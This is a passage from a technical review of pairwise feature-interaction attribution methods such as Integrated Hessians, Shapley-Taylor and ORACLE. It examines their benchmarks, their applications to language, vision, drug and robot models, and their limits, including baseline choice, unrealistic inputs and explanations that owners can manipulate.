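| Brackets | Zeros | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Brackets | Other bracket type | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Well-formed strings | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Palindromes | Zeros | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Palindromes | Well-formed strings | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
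| English | Zeros | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| English | Padding token | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

IH has a perfect result on the identity language with well-formed baselines, and Archipelago has one with corrupted baselines. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions is therefore too strong. But on the other tasks, IH's best result was always below Shapley–Taylor's.

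The choice of baseline explains much of the variation. Suppose the identity language has three symbols, the output is 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, and the input starts with "aa". If the baseline starts with "bb", changing one symbol breaks the rule and changing both restores it, so the pure interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. A corrupted baseline such as "ab" shares its first symbol with the input, so only the second position changes and the pure interaction is zero. Averaged over all possible starts, the pure interaction is 4/3 for well-formed baselines and 1/3 for corrupted ones.

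Replacing every bracket with one of the other type works well for a similar reason. The string stays well-formed if both brackets in a matching pair change type, but not if only one does, so each pair has a strong interaction. However, choosing this baseline requires already knowing the rule, which an explanation is supposed to reveal. Shapley–Taylor did almost as well, at 0.99, when Jumelet and Zuidema filled the gaps with symbols from other strings that agreed with the remaining ones. That approach needs only a source of realistic strings, but this is much harder to provide for English.

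With a baseline of zeros, IH did about as well as Shapley–Taylor on all three formal languages. It mostly fell behind when the baseline was another string. This is probably because IH moves gradually from one symbol's embedding to another's, through points that represent no symbol, while on-off methods always put a real symbol in each position, even if the combination is unusual. The networks were not trained on such in-between points, so their perfect accuracy on strings doesn't show how they behave there.

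Some results are also well below chance, such as 0.31 for IH and 0.24 for Archipelago on the identity language. As defined, the measure ranks signed scores, so a strong negative interaction with the correct partner gets the worst possible result. These methods may have found the right pair but given it a negative score.

The bracket network's perfect accuracy is weaker evidence that it matches brackets than Jumelet and Zuidema suggest. They corrupted each string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network could reach perfect accuracy just by counting. The explanations are better evidence that the network did match brackets. With swapped bracket types, group ablation ranked the true partner first every time, which it could not do for a network that treated all closing brackets of a type alike.

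The English results are harder to interpret because nobody knows whether RoBERTa uses the same grammatical relations as the analysis. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so some of the results above 0.5 could come from favouring nearby words. Jumelet and Zuidema do not compare the methods with a simple rule that does this.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Several recent benchmarks contain planted interactions but grade only single-feature scores. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models with known formulas. In one, a categorical feature c changes the weight on a numerical feature x from w₁ to w₂. With a baseline of zeros, the pure interaction when c is on is (w₂ − w₁)x. The benchmark computes each feature's correct score by setting that feature to its baseline, which gives w₂x for x and (w₂ − w₁)x for c. These scores include the interaction twice, so a method whose scores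 add up to the output cannot match them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a simulated dataset with interactions, but its correct scores are also for single features, computed by multiplying each input by the slope of the true function.

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests pairwise scores for a whole dataset instead of individual predictions. Its method, a form of functional ANOVA, divides each feature's range into bins and approximates the network's output by a sum of tables, one for each feature and one for each pair. It then adjusts the pair tables so that every row and column sums to zero, which removes the individual effects. The strength of a pair's interaction is the root mean square of the entries in its table.

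Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods that estimate Shapley-type interactions, including Faith-Shap and SHAP-IQ, but not with IH. They used simulated data with five features that are each −1 or +1, measurements of aerofoil noise with five inputs, and another regression dataset with about eight inputs. Their main measure equals 1 when a method ranks the five strongest pairs correctly. On this measure, ORACLE scored 1.00 on the simulated data, slightly above the other methods, and scored highest in nearly all the other comparisons.

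The standard of comparison favours ORACLE because Kim and colleagues define a pair's true strength as its ANOVA interaction in the network, which is what ORACLE estimates. On the simulated data, the two are mathematically equivalent. The Shapley methods would also rank those pairs perfectly if computed exactly, because for a term γxⱼxₖ, the pure interaction averaged over all 32 possible baselines is still γxⱼxₖ. With five features, an exact index needs only 32 model outputs per baseline, so sampling was unnecessary. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that different sampling or baselines might narrow the gap.

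The standard can also count correlation between features as interaction, because it uses the network's average output given the values of one or two features.

ORACLE's results vary with its settings. On the aerofoil data, the full method scored 0.91, but estimating each pair's table separately scored 0.99. In another run, increasing the number of bins from five to nine lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.85.

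Another measure tests whether a method finds the part of the table where an interaction is strongest. ORACLE scored almost zero on it for the simulated data. Kim and colleagues attribute this to interactions concentrated at a few points, but the true interaction, γxⱼxₖ, has the same size in all four cells of its table. There is no strongest part to find, so the low score is not evidence against ORACLE.

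### Where the tests agree

Integrated Hessians (IH) ranks pairs as well as the Shapley indices when a model is smooth and its interactions are mainly products of two numerical features. Janizek et al. and Tsang et al. both found this, as the formulas predict. On text, however, IH matched Shapley–Taylor only on some formal-language tests and did clearly worse on English sentences.

The input Hessian was unreliable in both sets of tests that included it. It did worse than IH on all five of Janizek and colleagues' functions. On the formal languages, it scored 0.93 for the identity rule, better than any method with a baseline of zeros, but only 0.41 for brackets and 0.52 for palindromes. Success on one simple rule is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on another.

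Changing the baseline can matter more than changing the method. On the identity language, changing the baseline raised IH's score from 0.31 to 1.00 for the same network. On brackets, it raised Shapley–Taylor's from 0.58 to 1.00. Janizek and colleagues found that averaging over training examples as baselines gave better rankings than using a single extreme baseline.

A method can also score poorly because it measures something different from what the benchmark lists. Sarpong and Commey call this disagreement without error. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the IG scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. The pure interaction falls from 1 to 0 because x₁ no longer differs from its baseline. A benchmark that lists features 1 and 2 as interacting would count that zero as a miss, although it is the correct score for this input and baseline.

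IH, Archipelago and ORACLE each came first or tied for first in a test that its own developers designed. Each test suited its developers' definition of an interaction, so the results are better evidence of which definition fits a task than of which method is best overall.

Nearly all of these tests evaluate only the order of the scores, not their size. On such tests, IH scores could all be half the size of the pure interactions and still get a perfect result. Kim and colleagues measure agreement in size, but they don't include IH. A simple, direct test would be to apply IH to hand-built models with known pure interactions of different shapes, such as x₁x₂ and x₃⁴x₄, and compare its scores with the known values.

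## What have pairwise explanations shown about real models?

For networks trained on real data, such as film reviews or medical records, researchers have two main ways to check a pairwise explanation. They can edit the input and see whether the output changes in the way the scores imply, as Butler, Kang and colleagues did with the altered trolley problem. They can also compare the scores with measurements that the model was not given, but in many published cases they have done neither.

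### Negation and saturation in film reviews

Janizek and colleagues trained two networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. DistilBERT, already trained on a large body of text, reached 91% accuracy on held-out sentences. A small convolutional network, which slides short filters along the text, was trained from scratch and reached 82%. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6%.

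In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive Integrated Hessians (IH) score, although "bad" is a negative word. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad". These scores fit the two predictions. Janizek and colleagues also cite them as a reason why DistilBERT is more accurate overall, but one sentence can't explain a gap of nine percentage points. Comparing the networks' accuracy on reviews with and without negation would be a better test. Janizek and colleagues also say that the convolutional network can't capture negation because it lacks pre-training and the expressive power of a deep transformer. But its filters span three or eight words, enough to read "not bad" at once, so the lack of pre-training is the more likely cause.

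In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the Integrated Gradients (IG) score of "painfully" is negative. The pairwise table shows a large positive interaction with "funny", but the other entries in the row for "painfully" outweigh it. In a review that praises a director for getting realistic performances from a "mainly nonprofessional cast", "nonprofessional" has a positive IG score but a negative diagonal entry. Janizek and colleagues interpret this as a negative word in a favourable context. Because the diagonal of an Integrated Hessians (IH) table also contains part of the interactions, running the network on the word alone would be a safer way to check whether the word itself is negative.

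In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact positively with one another. Janizek and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that each extra adjective adds less because the rating can only fall so far. The model's outputs support this explanation. DistilBERT's confidence that the review is negative was 99.81% with "bad" alone and 99.84% with all four adjectives. The log-odds, which undo the final conversion to probabilities, also rise by less than 3%, from 6.26 to 6.44. The network had therefore levelled off before that conversion, so the 100% limit on confidence was not the cause.

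Other pairs made less sense. The words "a good" had a negative interaction in a favourable review, and "this english" had a positive one in "there's little to love about this english trifle". Janizek and colleagues suggest several causes, including too little training data, a bias towards English films, and interactions among more than two words. Any of these is possible, but if we treat intuitive scores as patterns the model learned and odd scores as evidence of flaws in the data or the model, no example can count against the method. Removing or replacing the words would be a more informative test.

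### Pairs of leukaemia drugs

Janizek and colleagues did use outside data in a study of cancer drugs. They trained a network to predict how a leukaemia patient's cancer cells respond to two drugs given together. Each of the 12,362 samples was one drug pair tested on one patient's cells. Of the 1,235 features, 46 indicate which drugs are present, 112 describe the molecules that the drugs target, and 1,077 summarise the activity of groups of genes.

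Integrated Gradients ranked the presence of the drug Venetoclax as the most important feature, but the drug's score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed some of this variation to the other drug in the pair. For example, the network had learned a negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, so it predicted a smaller effect from the combination than the sum of their separate effects.

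To check this, Janizek and colleagues used the cells' responses to each drug alone, which the network had never seen. They calculated a standard measure called the combination index:

CI = (dose of a in the combination) / (dose of a alone) + (dose of b in the combination) / (dose of b alone)

Each dose is the amount needed to kill half the cells. If half the usual dose of each drug is enough in combination, the index is ½ + ½ = 1, which means no interaction. A lower index means the drugs reinforce each other, and a higher one means they work less well together. Among the samples with Venetoclax and Artemisinin, IH scores were higher where the index showed reinforcement (p = 2.31 × 10⁻⁴).

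The scores thus tracked real differences between patients, even though the baseline and the points between it and the input were unlike any training sample. Every training sample contained exactly two drugs, while the baseline contained none.

However, the data were only partly new to the network. The numerators in the index come from the response to the combination, which the network learned to predict. Any score that rises with the predicted response could therefore be related to the index, even if it contained no information about interactions. Comparing the index with the network's predictions would show how much the interaction score adds. The test also covers only one of the 1,035 pairs of 46 drugs.

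The interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin was also small. In the published plots, Venetoclax's IG scores range from about −0.05 to 0.15, while its interactions with Artemisinin reach only about −0.0025, so this pair explains little of the variation in Venetoclax's score. This may be because the network also receives each drug's targets as features, which could spread the drugs' interaction over several feature pairs.

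Janizek and colleagues also plotted the interaction against the activity of a group of cancer genes. The interaction tended to be more negative in patients in whom these genes were more active. They did not test this pattern on outside data, so it is a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

A network was trained to identify pulsars, a type of star, using a dataset that described 17,898 radio signals by eight features each. One feature, a measure of how peaked the signal is, predicted pulsars well on its own. Expected Hessians, the version of IH that averages over many baselines, showed that a second feature, the spread of another curve, mattered most when the first was between about 0 and 2. This matched a plot of the training data, in which most signals in that range with a low spread were not pulsars.

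### True of the model, not necessarily of the world

In their 2020 preprint, Janizek and colleagues describe their scores as "causal with respect to the model" and warn that the process behind the data may work differently. Biological data often contain correlated features and differences between laboratory batches. If a network relies on these, its interaction scores will reflect them.

Suppose a hidden quantity u determines an outcome, equal to u², and two instruments both measure u. A network could predict the outcome by multiplying the two readings. A correct explanation of the network would then show an interaction between the readings, even though adjusting either instrument would not change the outcome.

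A heart-disease example in the journal paper shows how easily readers can interpret a score causally. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 13 features of 238 patients, which then correctly classified 52 of 60 other patients. Single-feature scores showed that calcium in more of the major arteries raised the predicted risk. Pairwise scores showed that calcium in one artery raised the predicted risk less for women than for men.

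Janizek and colleagues connect this to the under-recognition of heart disease in women, and to evidence that women with the same risk factors are less likely to have the disease. The interaction score would look the same whether women were underdiagnosed or really had a lower risk. The interaction could also be due to chance, as only 65 patients in the whole dataset had calcium in exactly one artery. The same network predicted a higher risk for patients without chest pain than for patients with angina, which Janizek and colleagues suspect is a problem with the data. The interaction fits medical knowledge better, but it comes from the same data and network, so the same problem could affect it.

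Other researchers had already shown that a model's owner can manipulate single-feature explanations. In their preprint, Janizek and colleagues also expect interaction scores to be vulnerable, so a lender might manipulate them to hide a model's dependence on race or gender. They suggest leaving such explanations to impartial auditors or combining the explanations with tools that make the model more robust.

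### Language models and image models

Baniecki and colleagues applied meta-attributions, which measure how one feature influences another's attribution, to Google's Gemma 3 language models. They computed the single-token scores with AttnLRP, which passes credit for the output backwards through a transformer's layers. They averaged the scores over up to 100 tokens of each answer.

One of the 21 prompts asks whether a recipe containing honey butter is suitable for a vegan guest. AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest. The pairwise scores added links between "is" and "vegan" and between "honey" and "butter". In a radiology report, the strongest pairs included "chest" with "CT", but also "class" with "ify", two pieces of one word. These links are plausible, but if replacing "honey butter" changed the answer, that would be stronger evidence that the model uses them.

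Baniecki and colleagues marked two to four pairs in each prompt that they expected to interact, and counted how many ranked near the top. They compared this count with the one from a ranking based on single-token scores, in which a pair's score was the absolute value of the sum of its two tokens' scores. This puts the single-token method at a disadvantage, because the scores of two important tokens can cancel out if they have opposite signs. Many of the marked pairs are neighbouring words, so a rule that favours neighbours might do well. Baniecki and colleagues call the study a qualitative showcase and say a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

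Their experiment on vision-language encoders has a clearer standard. These models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, measure how well a caption matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into a grid and named one to four of the objects in the caption. They then measured how much of an explanation's total score linked each word to the part of the grid that showed its object. A random explanation scores 0.25. The results with all four objects named were:

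| Encoder | Best single-feature map | Best meta-attribution | FIxLIP | exCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| SigLIP-2 (large) | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

A single-feature method can't do well here because it produces the same map for every word. If the map is correct for "koala", it is wrong for "laptop", so the average score is about 0.25 however accurate the map is. Two earlier pairwise methods, FIxLIP and exCLIP, are a fairer comparison. Meta-attributions did better than both on CLIP and SigLIP-2, tied with exCLIP on MetaCLIP-2, and took much less time to compute. The correct answers come from the photographs' labels and so don't depend on any explanation, but the test assumes that the encoder matches each word to the right object.

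The third experiment used FLUX.1, which generates images from text. An existing method, ConceptAttention, uses the model's internal activations to map where a concept such as "dog" appears in an image, but the map changes when the user adds other concepts. Baniecki and colleagues averaged each concept's map over all subsets of the other concepts. In photographs with several labelled objects, this raised the share of object pixels assigned to the right concept from 61% to 80% on one dataset and from 57% to 71% on another.

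However, the averaged map is still a score for one concept, so the improvement is not evidence for the pairwise scores. The pairwise scores in this experiment are also limited by how Baniecki and colleagues computed them. To avoid running the model again for every subset, they kept its activations fixed and recalculated only the last step, in which the concepts compete for shares of each image patch:

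share of concept i = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zᵢ is the match between concept i and the patch, and the sum covers the concepts present. Adding another concept always makes the denominator larger and the share of i smaller, so every influence of one concept on another is negative. The scores therefore show which concepts compete for a patch but can never show one concept strengthening another.

### Pairs of words and image patches

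In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) built a classifier with separate components for different kinds of evidence. Some components use only one source, such as text or images. One is for synergy, where two sources are informative together, and another is for redundancy, where either source would be enough. They scored word-patch pairs in the synergy component with the Shapley interaction index. For the redundancy component, they used a score that is high when one feature helps and adding the other changes little.

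One example used the poster and plot summary of a film about a piano teacher. An ordinary transformer's saliency maps highlighted musical and emotional words in the summary and mostly a face in the poster. The new classifier gave more weight to the piano in the poster and listed linked words and image patches. But this compares two different networks, so it doesn't show what pairwise scores would have added for the ordinary transformer.

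To test the pairs, Kim, Babiker and colleagues took the top 10% of features from each source, listed all pairs between the two sources, and removed 5% of these pairs. They compared pairs with high interaction scores to random pairs from the same list. These are the results for the two datasets that combine text and images, measured by F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for film genres and by accuracy for hate speech in tweets:

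| Task and component | Nothing removed | Random pairs removed | High-scoring pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres, synergy | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Film genres, redundancy | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.593 |
| Hate speech, synergy | 0.7004 | 0.6796 | 0.6798 |
| Hate speech, redundancy | 0.7004 | 0.6839 | 0.6745 |

Kim, Babiker and colleagues conclude that removing high-scoring pairs always does more harm than removing random pairs, but this was not true for synergy in the hate-speech task. On film genres, removing random pairs caused a drop about nine tenths as large as removing high-scoring pairs did for synergy, and about three quarters as large for redundancy. Most of the damage therefore came from removing important features, however they were paired. The results come from one trained network per dataset, and each pair's score is averaged over only four random contexts, so small differences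 may be noise.

The number of features removed may also have differed. Twenty pairs could involve 40 different features, or far fewer if some features appear in several pairs. If the high-scoring pairs shared more features than the random ones, removing them did similar damage with fewer features removed, and the test would understate their importance. Removing equal numbers of features would avoid this problem.

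### Robots that need different inputs at different times

Changing one of a robot's inputs can alter everything that happens afterwards. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm, on 30 simulated tasks. The model receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the arm's position, and a written instruction. They divided one successful run of each task into three to six phases, based on changes in the arm's movements. Each feature was one type of input during one phase. To remove a feature, they replaced the input with an average value or, for the instruction, with empty text. They then ran the simulation to the end and recorded whether the robot succeeded.

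Single-feature Shapley values alone showed that the most important type of input changed at least once between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In spatial arrangement tasks, for example, the wrist camera mattered most early on, and the arm's position became more important later.

The pairwise scores measured how an earlier input affects the value of a later one. Kim and Park averaged the second difference over 32 contexts that varied in how many other inputs were present. The strongest positive interaction was between the wrist camera in an earlier phase and the arm's position in a later one. About 31% of pairs had negative interactions, which suggests that the later input in those pairs can partly replace the earlier one.

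For each task, they tested the strongest positive and negative pairs, another strong pair and two pairs with scores near zero in 32 new contexts. The positive pairs again had an average interaction of 0.18, or 18 percentage points of success. The negative pairs averaged −0.07 and were less consistent, while the near-zero pairs stayed near zero. Testing in new contexts reduces the risk of picking pairs that looked strong by chance, although these contexts came from the same simulated tasks and used the same replacement values.

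One of the paper's main results is less informative, because its direction follows from how Kim and Park selected the pairs and only its size is new. They selected pairs with negative interactions, which means that the later input helps more when the earlier one is missing. Across the 1,046 pairs, the later input raised the success rate by 8.2 percentage points when the earlier input was missing and by 2.5 when it was present.

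Their analysis also covered the robot's path, which the interaction scores do not capture. In 62.5% of the negative interactions where losing the earlier input had pushed the arm off course, the later input helped the robot succeed without returning it to its original path. The robot had apparently found another way to complete the task. The study tested one model in simulation and based the phases on a single successful run per task, so it is not yet known whether physical robots behave the same way.

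### Do people understand the scores?

No published study seems to have tested whether seeing pairwise attribution scores helps people understand a model better or make better decisions. The 2021 survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* called for more advanced user studies and noted that interactions are often hard to visualise and understand.

The closest evidence comes from *EUCA* (2021), a study of how non-specialists respond to different forms of explanation. One form was a heatmap showing how a prediction varies with two features, such as age and body weight for the risk of diabetes. Only a few participants could interpret it correctly. Participants wanted to choose the pairs of features themselves, and one suggested that the system should point out the important combinations. A system could use pairwise scores to select these combinations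 without showing users the scores.

Research on single-feature explanations gives little reason to assume that more detail will help. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) found that these explanations were only marginally useful to people making decisions and sometimes led to worse decisions. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports randomised trials in which people estimated ages with a model's help. Adding explanations did not significantly affect their accuracy, trust or understanding, and even faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust.

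But context can help. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examined words whose scores in a sentiment model seem wrong to people. Without further information, participants did no better than chance at guessing whether the model treated a word as positive or negative. Examples combined with information about how the word was distributed in the data were among the most effective aids. A pairwise score also gives context for a word, but as a number instead of an example, and nobody has compared the two. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise explanations inevitably require more mental effort from the user.

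## What does a table of pairwise scores leave out?

For 20 features, a pairwise table contains 210 different scores, 20 for single features and 190 for pairs. The same features form 1,048,575 non-empty groups, and in the Möbius transform each group can have its own pure effect. Even if every score is exact, the table has only one score for about every 5,000 possible effects. Adding scores for the 1,140 triples would still leave almost 800 possible effects per score.

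The table loses little if nearly all the effects of groups of three or more features are zero. But it doesn't show whether they are, because a complete method has to include those effects in its 210 scores.

### Two models with the same table

Integrated Hessians (IH) gives the following two models identical tables at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros:

f = x₁x₂x₃

g = (4/9)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/9)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

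These are the two models from the discussion of triples, each divided by three. IH divides the product in f equally among the nine entries of the table, so every entry is 1/9. In g, each product of two features has a coefficient of 4/9, and IH puts a quarter of that in each of four entries, so the off-diagonal entries are 1/9. A diagonal entry gets 1/9 from each of the two products that contain its feature and −1/9 from the linear term, so it is also 1/9.

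The outputs of the two models agree only when all the features are on or all are off:

| Features on | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 0 | −1/9 |
| Any two | 0 | 2/9 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

For example, f is 0 at (1, 1, 0), while g is 4/9 − 2/9 = 2/9. Both tables correctly add up to 1, so the completeness check does not detect the difference between f and g.

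The gap can be as large as we like. Nine times the difference between f and g is

h = 9x₁x₂x₃ − 4(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

and every entry of its IH table at (1, 1, 1) is zero. Its output is also zero there, but it is 1 with one feature on and −2 with two. Because IH is linear, adding 1,000h to any model of these features leaves the table at (1, 1, 1) unchanged, while the output at (1, 1, 0) falls by 2,000.

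Other pairwise methods also give the same scores to different functions. Shapley–Taylor gives f and g different scores, but it scores f the same as (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/3, with zero for each feature and ⅓ for each pair. No linear method can avoid this entirely. A sum of products of 20 features can have 1,048,575 coefficients, which the method reduces to 210 scores, so at least 1,048,365 independent changes to the coefficients leave every score unchanged.

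IH tables at other inputs can help distinguish f from g. At (1, 1, 0), the table of f contains only zeros, while the table of g has 1/9 in both entries for the pair of features 1 and 2. A third application of IG, which Butler and colleagues use to score triples, also distinguishes f from g at the original input. But a model with four-way interactions can have the same triple scores as a different model.

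### The baseline decides what counts as interaction

The table also depends on a choice that is not part of the model. For x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Γ₁₁ | Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ | Γ₂₂ | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | −¼ | −¼ | 1¾ | −1 |

The output rises from 0 to 1 in all three cases, and each table is correct for its baseline. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so the interaction is zero. From (2, 0), x₁ falls while x₂ rises, and the interaction becomes negative. A statement that two features interact positively in a prediction is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

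A baseline of zeros can also have an unintended meaning. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous (*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, 2020). A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor stand-in for "unknown". It would also hide the danger in a patient whose blood sugar really was zero, just as a black baseline hides black pixels.

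Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines for images, and each has a drawback. The image furthest from the original differs from it in every pixel, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent absence. A blurred copy gives less weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines still requires choosing a distribution to draw them from. They reach no conclusion about which option is best.

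### Inputs that never occur

Few of the points between the baseline and the input resemble real data. For a photograph with a black baseline, they are darkened copies of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted an image classifier's output along such a path and found that the output rose early and then flattened. Much of the explanation therefore came from images close to the baseline, where the network's behaviour may be weak evidence of how it responds to ordinary photographs.

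Correlated features make this problem easy to see. Suppose a model predicts the volume of a cube from the length of an edge, x₁, and the area of a face, x₂. The formulas x₁x₂ and x₁³ are both right for every cube. For an edge of 2 and a face of 4, both give 8. But with a baseline of zeros, the IH table for x₁x₂ has 2 in all four entries, while the table for x₁³ has 8 in the edge's diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Halfway along the path from the baseline, the edge is 1 and the face is 2, which is impossible for a cube. The two formulas give 2 and 1 there, and no measurement of real cubes could show which is better.

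Even if the path stays among realistic inputs, a pairwise score can depend on how the model behaves at unrealistic ones. If two features are always equal in the data, x₁x₂ and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 agree along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but Γ₁₂ is ¼ for the first and 0 for the second. The mixed derivative depends on how the output changes when one feature moves without the other, which never happens in the data.

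Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. A score of zero for the other feature describes the model accurately, although that feature contains much the same information. Whether the zero is a fault depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the process behind the data.

The same freedom lets a model's owner manipulate explanations. The mixture c·x₁x₂ + (1 − c)·x₁³ predicts the volume of every cube correctly for any c. At the input above, its IH score Γ₁₂ is 2c and its pure interaction is 8c. By choosing c, the owner can give the interaction any size or sign without changing any prediction on real cubes, so an auditor who tests only accuracy would not notice.

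Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that other researchers had found attribution scores sensitive to changes in both the input and the model. Most of that work concerned gradient-based methods, but the cube example shows that on-off methods have the same problem, since they evaluate the model at an edge of 2 with a face of 0.

### Accurate models with different explanations

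Models can also end up with different explanations without anyone intending it. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their single-feature SHAP scores (estimates of Shapley values) on cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

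In one example from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, two models rated a defendant as high-risk. One explanation gave prior convictions as the main factor and the other gave age.

In a separate comparison, two small neural networks disagreed to this degree in 34.4% of cases, compared with 10.0% for two tree-based models. Similarly, according to Sturmfels and colleagues, image classifiers with different architectures can all perform well on ImageNet and still have very different attribution maps.

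These results concern models that share an answer, but such models can compute different functions. Two models that give probabilities of 51% and 99% both predict "yes". The models also differed in accuracy, from 79% for the logistic regression to 83% for the best tree-based model. Thackshanaramana reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds, but XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so the seed probably had no effect.

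The study did not test pairwise scores, but they are unlikely to agree better. A linear model has no interactions, so all its pairwise scores are zero. A tree-based model that has learned an interaction must have a different table, even when both make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between the two kinds of model to interactions in the process that generated the data, and argues that nearly every dataset with correlated features has them. The second claim needs separate evidence, because correlated features do not necessarily interact.

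The paper suggests averaging the correlations between several models' scores for each prediction. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. This is a useful test of whether an explanation depends on the choice of model, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is right about the model in use, which may work differently from the others.

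### One function, different internal steps

Janizek and colleagues consider implementation invariance essential, because without it the scores could reflect unimportant details of a network's structure. But this invariance also means the scores cannot show how a network arrives at its output.

For example, one network might multiply x₁ by x₂ directly. Another might compute

[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4

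which is the same function, so the two networks always have the same IH table. But suppose an engineer prunes the unit that computes (x₁ − x₂)². The second network then computes (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which is still 1 at (1, 1) but ¼ instead of 0 at (1, 0). The first network has no such unit to lose. No explanation based only on the original function could have predicted this difference.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesises that networks often contain separate mechanisms for what could be one shared concept, and that these mechanisms interfere with one another. It argues that a network's ability to generalise and keep learning depends on its internal organisation. If so, two networks with identical pairwise tables could respond very differently to further training.

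The network's internal steps matter to an engineer who plans to modify it, though they may not matter to a loan applicant who wants to know how the inputs affected a decision. Janizek and colleagues end their paper by calling for kinds of explanation other than feature attribution.

### Interactions between internal components

Researchers also look for interactions inside the network. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy one component's activation from one run into the other. The change in output is supposed to measure the component's importance. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the result depends on which run the activation comes from.

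Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output when the network runs on a but component M keeps its value from a′. Adding M's normal activation to the run on a′ changes the output by Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). Removing it from the run on a lowers the output by Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). The second effect minus the first is

Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

This is the four-term formula for a pure pairwise interaction, with the component and the rest of the network in place of two input features. For smooth networks, it also equals the average of the Hessian over the whole parallelogram between the four runs, multiplied by the changes in the component and in the rest. IH uses the Hessian only along a diagonal line and weights the points on that line unevenly.

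Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this interaction for all 144 attention heads in the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". They recorded how much higher the model scored the correct name, "Anna", than the wrong one. The altered prompts had no repeated name.

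One head that copies the correct name had the largest effect, 2.58, when added to the altered run. Removing it from the normal run lowered the preference by only 0.29, which ranked 12th. By contrast, nine heads that help to detect the repeated name did almost nothing when added alone, but all ranked in the top 26 when removed from the normal run.

Removing heads in pairs and groups revealed further effects that a table of scores for input words would not contain. Removing one backup head normally lowered the preference by 0.05, but by 0.31 when the heads it backs up had already been removed. Removing the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the preference by 4.75, yet removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

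Heads present the same difficulties as input features, however. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ groups, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider an exact search intractable for current models. The altered prompt also acts as a baseline. When it only swapped the two names, the correlation between the rankings from adding and removing heads rose from 0.51 to 0.92. Four heads also dropped out of the top 26, including the one that had ranked second.

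For one step of a transformer, a pairwise table can be exact. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions in the text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the activations at each position as a sum of "internal features", directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. If the two positions have internal features vᵢ and wⱼ with strengths aᵢ and bⱼ, the score is

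Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ · vᵢᵀW wⱼ

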